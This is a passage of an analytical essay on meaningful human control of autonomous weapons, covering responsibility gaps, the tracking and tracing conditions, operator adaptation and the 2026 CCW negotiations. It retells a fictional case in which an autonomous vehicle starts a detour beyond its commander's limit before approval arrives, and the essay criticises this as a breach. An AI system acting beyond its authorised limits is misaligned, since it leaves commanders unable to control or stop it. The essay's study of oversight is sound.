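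In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) applies the idea to soldiers. Devitt distinguishes "bad apples", who know how they should behave and deliberately do otherwise, from "cooked apples", who are sane and well-meaning but whose reduced role in a complex system has left them unable to understand the situation or act properly on it. Devitt holds that cooked apples are not responsible for their decisions.

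Real cases are often less clear. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lists the candidates for responsibility: the car's designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads, and Uber. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been streaming a television programme and so bore some of the blame. But the job was to watch a car that usually drove itself, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring. Someone who did something wrong can still be a crumple zone if they also take the blame for other people's decisions.

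### Whom do people blame?

Kneer and Christen tested how people assign blame in a case based on Sparrow's. In it, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Some participants read about an experienced human pilot, and others about an AI pilot called EMEX2 that was "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were. The analysis covered 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

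Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. In all three countries they held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, by 0.6 standard deviations in the United States and twice that in Germany. But the AI pilot's average responsibility rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from the middle in Japan. Contrary to what Sparrow had expected, participants did not find the idea of a responsible machine absurd.

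They also held the general more responsible for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human one, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. This is the opposite of what Kneer and Christen write in their discussion, that people partly exculpate commanders who work with an autonomous system. The average rating for the general and the pilot together did not change significantly. Participants did consider the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb, so some of the blame that would have fallen on a person fell on a machine.

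The philosopher John Danaher had predicted that people would want someone to blame even when nobody deserved it, and warned that manufacturers or users could exploit this by directing blame at the robot. The experiment makes that danger more plausible. But the story described EMEX2 as making its own decisions, which may have encouraged participants to imagine that it had a mind. They might blame a weapon less if it had simply mistaken one kind of vehicle for another. The experiment also didn't test Elish's idea, because nobody in the story had a minor supervisory role. Researchers could test it by adding an operator who had five seconds to abort the attack.

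### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what kind of control a person must have to be fairly held responsible for what a machine does. They think assigning responsibility to someone who lacked control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. They build on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which has two parts.

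One part is that the process behind a person's decision must respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it must enable the person to recognise strong reasons for or against an action and lead them to act on those reasons. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street and recognise that they ought to help, but be unable to act on that reason because they can't go outside.

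The other part is ownership. People own a decision process if they see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those choices, and if they base both beliefs on appropriate evidence. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that isn't their own.

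Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines by treating an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act. They draw on Clark and Chalmers's idea of the extended mind, but their account doesn't require the weapon to be an agent. The weapon can be like the coin, something a person has chosen to rely on.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the idea of reasons-responsiveness to derive a condition they call tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a sensor reports that there are no children near a target. On Nozick's account, it tracks that fact only if it would have reported children had there been any. A broken sensor that always reports "no children"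 will sometimes be right, but it doesn't track whether children are present. Similarly, a weapon tracks a commander's reasons only if it would behave differently if those reasons changed.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that tracking depends on how well a machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons and goals, whereas engineers usually think of control as a causal connection between a controller and a machine. The reasons and goals don't have to be the operator's. A self-driving car should follow the traffic laws even if its passenger would prefer to speed.

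The tracing condition comes from ownership. It requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for it. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a commander who can't intervene during a strike may be responsible for having launched the weapon.

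Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a person to approve each attack. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, also argues that armies can permissibly use weapons that select and attack targets with no human input at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this only as a possibility for the future. In 2018 they thought existing robots in unpredictable environments could not track the reasoning that the laws of war require, and they doubted that commanders could meet the tracing condition. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can follow the law in that place, whether the enemy could take it over and whether staff could switch it off at once.

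### Applying the conditions to a strike

Imagine a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy rocket launchers in a farming district. The drone recognises launchers by their tubes. It attacks a lorry carrying irrigation pipes and kills the driver.

The commander wanted to destroy launchers and spare civilians, so a drone that tracked those reasons would have left the lorry alone. Even destroying a real launcher would not prove that the drone was tracking both reasons. If it would also have fired with children standing beside the launcher, it would not have been tracking the reason to spare civilians.

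Now suppose an engineer who tested the drone knew it confused pipes with launch tubes, but assumed the commander would keep it away from farms. The commander accepted responsibility for the strike, but thought the drone could tell pipes from launch tubes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case and conclude that there is a responsibility gap, because nobody both understands the weapon and knows they are responsible for it. Small changes to the case can change that conclusion.

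| Version of the story | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer knows about the flaw, and the commander doesn't | No | No |
| The commander knows about the flaw and uses the drone only in empty desert | Yes | Yes |
| The commander knows about the flaw, sends the drone to the farms anyway and doesn't care who dies | Yes, on their account | Yes |
| An update fixes the flaw, but nobody who designs or uses the drone properly understands it any more | Yes | No |

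In the desert, the drone meets the tracking condition because there are no pipes for it to confuse with launchers. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a separate lane.

More surprisingly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the drone in the version with the callous commander is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants. They stress that a system under such control can still serve bad purposes. But their definition requires the system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, and the lorry driver's life was surely one of those.

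Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in the word "reasons", which can mean what moves someone to act or what counts for or against an action. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track reasons in the second sense. The callous commander's drone then fails the tracking condition. This seems right as a judgement about the weapon, but the commander is still plainly guilty. So if Veluwenkamp is right, tracking is a test of whether a weapon behaves acceptably, and someone can be responsible for a strike even when the weapon fails it.

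Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. The system should have explicit limits on where it can operate and where it morally ought to, which would have kept the drone away from farms. People and machines should have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities, so the commander would have known about the pipes. People's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability, which protects operators from becoming crumple zones. Finally, the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to the human decisions behind them, so that an investigator could find out who approved flights over farmland. The team arrived at these properties by brainstorming across disciplines and illustrated them with self-driving cars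 and hiring software. The proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether they prevent failures.

### What if people adapt to the machine?

Tracking assumes that people have reasons and machines respond to them. The reciprocity objection is that, if control runs both ways, machines also influence which reasons people have.

A hypothetical military unit uses scoring software for three years. At first, its analysts want two independent sources before they label anyone a militant. The software displays phone contacts but not interviews, and most of the people the analysts label militants have scores of at least seven out of ten. By the third year, the analysts treat a seven as strong evidence and rarely look for another source. The developers have also adjusted the scores to fit the analysts' past labels.

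The software now matches the analysts' reasons very closely. If they began to demand more evidence, the developers would adjust the software again, and it would list fewer names. The analysts can predict what it will do, and they accept responsibility for their approvals. The unit seems to meet both conditions, although its analysts have become worse at noticing what the software leaves out.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature of the room. But a thermostat's setting also matches the temperature of the room, because the thermostat changes the room. A system's behavior could likewise match people's reasons because the system gave them those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test doesn't check for this. It covers only how the system would behave if people's reasons changed.

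The change this objection describes is possible but not established. Experiments show that software can change a person's answer in a particular case, but not that it changes their standards over several years. The limits on operators' thinking, knowledge and time that Schwarz describes make such a change more likely. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recognise that people adapt, citing drivers who speed when they have steering assistance. They suggest the car could switch to a safe fallback or draw the driver's attention back to the road. These measures would help a distracted driver, but not one who now thinks speeding is fine.

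Kozlovski raises a related problem that occurs when the reasons for two options don't settle which is better. If two strikes are equally justified and the software lists one first, an analyst may choose that one and later come to see the ranking as a reason. In such cases, the software can greatly influence decisions without anyone making a detectable mistake.

Veluwenkamp's reading of "reasons" is a partial answer. Whether a score of seven is enough evidence to kill someone doesn't depend on what the analysts have come to believe, so the software could match their standards perfectly and still fail the tracking condition. But somebody has to judge whether the software responds to the right reasons, and if everyone who could judge has adapted their standards to it, they will approve it anyway.

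### The manipulation problem

Philosophers of free will have long debated a similar problem. In an example from Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who has developed her values over many years. Her colleague Beth cares about many other things, until their dean has her brainwashed overnight to have the same values as Ann. The two now want the same things and respond to reasons in the same way. Yet most people think Ann governs herself and Beth, at least at first, does not. If they are right, autonomy depends on how people came to have their values, not only on how they think now.

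Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation removes responsibility. Harry Frankfurt held that responsibility depends on whether people identify with their desires, however they acquired them. Derk Pereboom argues that if manipulation removes responsibility, ordinary causes do too, because nobody chooses the causes that ultimately shape their character.

Two analysts could differ in the way Ann and Beth do. Both approve anyone who scores seven or more. One adopted this standard after studying old cases and learning how many people with that score were militants. The other fell into it while approving a thousand names, without ever learning which approvals were wrong. They would make the same decision about the next name, but we have much more reason to trust the analyst who studied the cases.

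The comparison with brainwashing has limits. The dean meant to change Beth, while perhaps nobody meant to change the analysts, who also adapted slowly and had some chance to notice. More importantly, people often develop good judgement by working with machines. Radiologists learn to see tumours by looking at thousands of scans, and no sensible account of control would disqualify them for that.

The problem is influence that people have no way to check. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition partly addresses this, because it requires people's beliefs about the effects of their choices to rest on appropriate evidence. An analyst who never learns about mistaken strikes lacks that evidence. But if the analyst's superiors decided not to collect it or pass it on, they are responsible in much the same way as the driver who chose to drink.

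### Can the account be repaired?

One repair is to require that the people who make a decision developed their judgement with some evidence from outside the system and a real chance to reject the system's standards. This would distinguish the two analysts. An army can't directly inspect how someone's judgement developed, but it can record whether analysts learned the work without the software and whether they hear about their mistakes.

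Frankfurt's followers would object that someone with a bad history might still judge well. They may be right about whether the person is responsible for a decision. But before a strike, an army needs to know how an analyst will handle unfamiliar cases, and the analyst's history is some of the best evidence it has.

Independent training and review would help more directly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend training because commanders may overestimate what a weapon can do. But training can also cause the problem if trainees get marks for agreeing with the software, because they will learn to predict its output rather than judge it. Trainees should start with old files whose answers investigators have already established, without seeing any scores.

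Reviewers from outside the unit could also judge a sample of past cases without seeing the software's output. If the unit approved 90 of 100 names and the reviewers would have approved 60, the unit would have to explain the difference, though the reviewers wouldn't necessarily be right. Repeating the comparison every year would show whether the difference was growing. The reviewers must not use the same software in their own work, or they may adapt to it too.

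Another reply places responsibility earlier, with commanders and designers. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop this idea for AI agents that take many small actions on their own. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. Checking every message would defeat the agent's purpose, but periodically reviewing overall patterns would miss too much. They propose that the user set an agenda beforehand, consisting of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must ask for help. The user later inspects what happened and revises the agenda.

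The agenda is meant to capture what Baum and colleagues call distal reasons, such as keeping unpublished research confidential. A proximal reason concerns a single action, such as sending a particular draft. A system can respond well to proximal reasons without responding to distal ones. For instance, the drone in the farming district might accurately attack every object with tubes, even though its commander's broader aim was to protect the people who live there.

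Writing an agenda also helps with the reciprocity objection, because it records a standard before anyone has become used to the system. But Baum and colleagues want users to keep revising the agenda, partly using the logs and justifications the system produces. A user who has adapted to the system could then relax the agenda a little with each revision. An army could prevent this by requiring someone outside the unit to approve every relaxation. An army would also have less room to learn from mistakes than a user who can apologise for a bad email, because it cannot undo a strike.

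According to Baum and colleagues, whoever sets the agenda has "strict moral answerability" for the results. That person must explain and justify what happened, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Kozlovski distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy. Sparrow wanted a guarantee that somebody deserves punishment, but strict answerability guarantees only that somebody owes the lorry driver's family an explanation. That is reasonable, since some deaths may be nobody's fault.

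However, it would be unfair to hold commanders responsible for flaws they had no chance to discover. Like operators lower in rank, they would then be moral crumple zones, taking the blame for the system's failures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by also giving designers a duty to build systems whose users can check whether the system will let them do what they ought to do.

### Should "command" replace "control"?

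Some writers want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control". Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, prefers "mindful human control", which focuses on the human mind. Devitt, and later a group of researchers in Australia, proposed "meaningful human command", though they mean somewhat different things by it.

Some machines act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. To deal with this, Devitt proposes that people make the important decisions before a mission. The commander would work through simulations with lawyers and engineers, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones. The commander would then sign an "advance control directive" stating what the system may do, where it may operate, which risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for each function.

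The model is the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt admits this is a discouraging precedent. There is a good deal of evidence that these directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways patients didn't plan for. Devitt replies that an army can restrict a machine to a few functions and that the machine won't change its mind. But the enemy can still do something nobody planned for.

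Devitt also holds that commanders can't be responsible if they lack relevant information, or if coercion, manipulation or automation bias has undermined their judgement. The requirement is demanding and sensible, but advance planning doesn't ensure that commanders meet it. A commander who plans with AI-run simulations may adopt the simulations' built-in assumptions and write them into the directive.

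In *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose a different version based on mission command, a military philosophy in which commanders state the purpose and limits of a mission and let subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that direct control of every machine would waste the machines' speed and require a constant radio link that an enemy could jam. These are real military problems, but the paper defines meaningful human control as direct oversight with the capacity to intervene, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require. A clear statement of the commander's purpose could be one way to meet their tracking condition, so the two approaches are closer than the change from "control" to "command" suggests.

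Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story in which an autonomous vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends the commander a message, but it is in a communications dead zone and starts the detour before the message gets through. When the message arrives partway through the detour, the commander approves the change. The soldier reaches the hospital. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's decision as the kind of initiative that mission command encourages.

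The detour was probably the right choice, but the commander approved it too late to affect whether the vehicle set off. The case is also unusually easy, because the detour was meant to save a life and the extra 2% did little harm. If a weapon went beyond its permitted area to pursue a target, that would still be a breach even if the commander approved the attack afterwards. Repeated approvals could also produce the kind of adaptation that worries critics of tracking. A commander who has accepted 7% several times may set the next limit at 7% without deciding that 5% was too strict.

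Hepworth and colleagues think the responsibility gap is not real, because a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment. They would hold the whole military unit accountable. But a complete chain of decisions also led to the attack on the lorry, and nobody in it both understood the drone's flaw and felt responsible for the result. Holding the unit accountable could lead to compensation and better procedures, but it could also make it harder to find out who knew about the flaw and used the drone anyway.

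Mission command works partly because subordinates are people. Hepworth and colleagues accept that its principle of mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, but think a commander's well-founded confidence in the machine may be enough. Baum and colleagues point out that human subordinates, unlike machines, absorb their organisation's values through training and experience, and that a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. A lieutenant who exceeds an order also knows that there may be an inquiry. Without these safeguards, a commander has much less assurance that a machine will respect the purpose behind an order.

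"Command" is a good word for setting the purpose and limits of a mission, but a person can give orders without being able to make a machine follow them. Anyone who adopts the term still needs to ask what the commander can stop, and until when. In the story about the wounded soldier, the commander could not stop anything while the vehicle was out of contact. That may be acceptable for an ambulance on a forest track, but an army would need a much stronger justification to accept it for a weapon.

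## What have states agreed about human control of weapons?

States have agreed to very few binding rules on human control or command of weapons. As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or sets a minimum level of human control over them. The general laws of war still apply, so attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful.

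These rules assume that somebody is making a decision, but they don't specify how much time or information that person needs. The meaning of "feasible" can also be disputed. An army might claim that its officers checked as much as they could in 20 seconds, and a critic would answer that the army chose to give them only that long.

### Ten years of talks

States have mostly discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts for national delegations to discuss the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

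The parties adopted 11 guiding principles in November 2019, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. A third is that "human-machine interaction" should ensure lawful use, but can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. An engineer who set a weapon's limits years before a battle could therefore count as the human in the interaction.

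The principles don't bind anyone. *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, points out that France and Germany presented the same text as a political declaration, which let them say they had kept an earlier promise to work towards one.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on this subject aren't binding. It has passed one each year since 2023. Resolution 80/57, from 2025, reaffirmed the existing rule that states must not use any weapon that they can't use in compliance with the laws of war. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a further resolution on 29 October 2026.

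In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the experts a more specific task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a document with no legal force, so states that disagreed about whether to have a treaty could still work on the wording. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026.

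### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties then had to decide at their review conference in November 2026 what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol quickly. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also leading to a draft protocol.

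The conference kept the two-year period but dropped the commitment to a protocol. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the parties approved a final document mandating the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, the mandate is for states "to elaborate by consensus". Any party can therefore hold up the wording during the drafting and object again when the parties decide on the instrument's legal force.

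The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Its delegate had explained this position more fully at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying the law, but thinks each state should choose its own forms and methods. A state could sincerely hold this view even if its crews only press a button.

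The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Both reactions are reasonable. Drafting an instrument is progress from the experts' previous task of formulating elements, but the parties have left open the question that divided them most.

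Campaigners' counts of supportive states vary because they measure different things.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 130 states | General support for a binding instrument, at any time since monitoring began |
| 98 states | Support for a binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one, at the November conference |
| 76 states | Support for negotiating on the basis of the experts' text, by early September |

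The first and last figures come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The middle one comes from Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition behind that project. The headline of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes all 98 as supporting binding rules, while Jurist describes them as supporting such rules or open to negotiating them. On any of these counts, the supporters could write a treaty among themselves, as other states did when they banned landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

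### Three ways to control a weapon

Any instrument would have to specify what human control consists of. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, distinguishes three modes of control.

People can control a weapon's parameters by limiting what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. They can control the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians away while it operates. They can also exercise control through human-machine interaction, by supervising the weapon and stepping in when necessary.

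The drone that mistook a lorry's irrigation pipes for rocket launchers shows how these methods differ. A commander could have prevented the driver's death by barring the drone from farmland, closing the road, or having an operator watch the video and call off the attack. The last method depends on someone noticing an error within seconds, which Bainbridge and later researchers found people do badly. People can decide on the other two in advance, with time to consult colleagues and look for other evidence.

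Limits on a weapon's parameters also hold when its supervisor isn't paying attention. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target 5% of the time. If its commander limits it to four attacks per mission, it will make an average of 0.2 mistakes per mission even if nobody catches any. Without a limit, it might attack 100 targets and make five mistakes.

Machines can also influence planning, however. If a commander uses software to estimate where civilians are likely to be, an error in the software can put the drone in the wrong place before any operator starts watching it. Limits set before launch also cannot account for a family that arrives afterwards, unless someone is watching.

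### Human judgement in the experts' draft

*Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December 2025 draft by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), combines all three modes. Its central provision is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that states use these weapons lawfully. According to Digital Watch, a November 2024 draft would have prohibited systems that lacked such control. The December 2025 draft instead describes this control as needed and lists measures that states "should" take.

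| Mode of control | Measures in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Weapon parameters | Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks; make sure the weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention |
| Environment of use | Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, to reduce the risk to civilians |
| Human-machine interaction | Make sure people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself; provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training |

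The phrase "context-appropriate" is imprecise. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether it allows people to exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. The measures in the draft suggest that it does, since most of them concern limits that people set before launch and none requires a person to approve each attack.

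Most of the draft assumes that operators will judge well if they have the right information. Under the draft, states should test each weapon realistically so that people know its limits, train the people who use it, and give them displays they can understand. These measures are useful, and Schwarz's worry about what operators know is a good reason for them. But they assume that operators already have judgement when they come to the machine, and an operator can understand a display perfectly and still believe it too quickly.

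Only one provision in the draft recognises that a weapon could make its operator's judgement worse. It says that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts in March, describes automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control. It also calls for removing a phrase that separates this group of measures from states' legal obligations.

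The provision is brief and doesn't name any measures. An army could arguably comply by hiding the software's answer until the operator has recorded their own, or by adding one slide to a training course. The provision also deals with only one of the ways machines may influence people. It would not cover analysts whose standards have gradually adapted to the software's scores, because they no longer see accepting a high score as a mistake.

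The draft regulates changes in the machine much more closely than changes in how its crew uses it. A weapon must not be able to alter its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. If engineers modify a weapon in a way that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets, the state should review it again. The draft includes no such review for when the weapon stays the same but its crew starts checking each target for ten seconds instead of a minute, even though that change could kill just as many people.

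### What changed in September 2026

The chair circulated further drafts in 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation, which found that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day of the talks. They removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that people take ethical considerations into account, and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack.

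The loss of predictability matters to operators as well as engineers, because nobody can learn when an erratic system is likely to fail. The ICRC had told delegations in August that these requirements were essential to meaningful human control. Some of the idea remains, since In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the agreed safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

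The central phrase changed too, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to attach "human" to both words. Without it, "control" might include control by a computer. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. If other states read the text the same way, the change will have little effect.

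Human Rights Watch also asked delegates to keep the references to preventing bias. IANS does not list these references among the deletions, but that is only weak evidence that the provision on automation bias was kept. Even if it was, the provision has no legal force by itself.

Even the stronger wording in the final text may add little to the law. On the last day of the talks, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that it reads every "must" in the text as referring to obligations states already have. It also said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye spoke only for itself, but its statement shows how states could adopt the text by consensus while disagreeing about what they had accepted.

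Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations" but still a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. Human Rights Watch reaches a similar conclusion in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known national standard is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without the agreement of Congress or other countries.

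It also contains more specific rules. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, see its status and follow clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

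American officials defend the word "appropriate" because the right amount of human involvement varies by situation. A fixed review time short enough for a Phalanx crew to stop an incoming missile would be too short for an officer deciding whether to bomb a house.

The disadvantage is that the standard can fall while its wording stays the same. If American officers came to regard ten seconds as appropriate for checking a target, the directive would allow ten seconds. Review by senior officials gives some protection, because the reviewers don't operate the weapon and may have kept an older standard. However, the directive exempts from this review some operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden, large-scale attacks. These resemble the air defence systems that Bode and Watts studied, in which the human role had already become very small.

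The directive's rules on interfaces rest on much the same assumption as the experts' draft, that a trained person with a clear display will make a good decision. A clear display helps an operator notice that a weapon has malfunctioned, but it helps less when the weapon is working normally and has misclassified its target.

### The Red Cross proposals

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC endorsed the draft then under discussion as a basis for negotiations and proposed two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can set off, and any whose target profile represents a person. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

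Some things are military objectives only because of how someone is using them. In the ICRC's example, an army borrows a civilian bus to carry troops and then returns it to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon with the bus on its target list might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians. A weapon that targets only tanks is much less likely to hit something that has become civilian, because a tank won't switch to civilian use between launch and impact.

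The ICRC gives a similar reason for the ban on targeting people. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could attack people autonomously without a serious risk that the attack would be unlawful. It also fears that police forces would use such weapons, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

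Both proposals require less of the operator than the American directive or the experts' text. They take the hardest decisions away from autonomous weapons, so they don't rely on a supervisor to catch mistakes about who is a combatant. They are also harder to weaken over time, because a weapon's target profile either represents a person or doesn't, whereas a crew's idea of what counts as enough time may slowly change.

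They wouldn't remove the need for judgement. Troops can travel in an ambulance's path, and a tank may be parked beside a block of flats, so somebody must still decide whether an attack would cause excessive harm. The ICRC therefore also wants to keep the draft's measures on human control. States that object to new prohibitions can also argue, as Russia did in September, that autonomous weapons may reduce the harm war does to civilians. If a weapon turned out to recognise surrender more reliably than soldiers do, a complete ban on targeting people would give up that benefit. Nobody has shown such reliability in combat, and developers would have to show it against enemies trying to deceive the weapon.

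### Systems that only advise

All the proposals in Geneva depend on how an autonomous weapon is defined, and the definition the experts adopted in September is broad in some respects. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, when no operator intervenes. Aurel Sari, in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The new wording could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and a third machine fires. Sari thinks states might then have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon by itself.

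In this definition, autonomy is a property of an arrangement, a view Suchman would recognise. But the arrangement consists only of weapons and technology. The operator is outside it and may or may not intervene.

On the last day of the talks, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon with an automatic mode therefore seems to count even when its crew fires it by hand. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. The definition would presumably cover a drone that chose its own target among the tanks in a valley, but not a Ukrainian drone that follows the one vehicle its pilot marked.

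Lavender, as a decision support system, also falls outside this definition. The experts' final text doesn't include the provision on reviewing targets identified by AI, which might have come closest to covering Lavender's users. The general laws of war still apply to them, but a treaty based on this definition would add no rules on how they should verify a target.

An agreement outside the CCW does cover decision-support systems, because it applies to military AI in general. The United States launched this Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't binding, and training is its only remedy for that risk. Training would not give more time to an officer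 whose superiors allow 20 seconds for each name.

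## What should the rules require if machines reshape human control?

People who call for human control of weapons often mean that a person must approve each target. This rule would cover a Lavender user as well as the operator of an autonomous weapon. Its value depends on whether the causal, constitutive or conceptual claim is true, as does the value of the main alternatives, which are limits on what a weapon may do and an outright ban.

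Suppose an army wants to destroy military lorries in a valley where civilians also drive. Over a month, its software would select 200 vehicles, 180 of them military and 20 civilian. Under the approval rule, an officer looks at each vehicle before an attack. A careful officer with enough time spots 18 of the 20 civilian vehicles, while a hurried one who has come to trust the software spots four. Neither rejects a military lorry.

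Under the alternative rule, nobody checks individual vehicles, but the weapon may attack only lorries, at most 50 times, during set hours and on a stretch of road the army has closed to civilians. On that road, the weapon selects a wrong target one time in 50. If the closure fails, it does so one time in ten, as in the rest of the valley.

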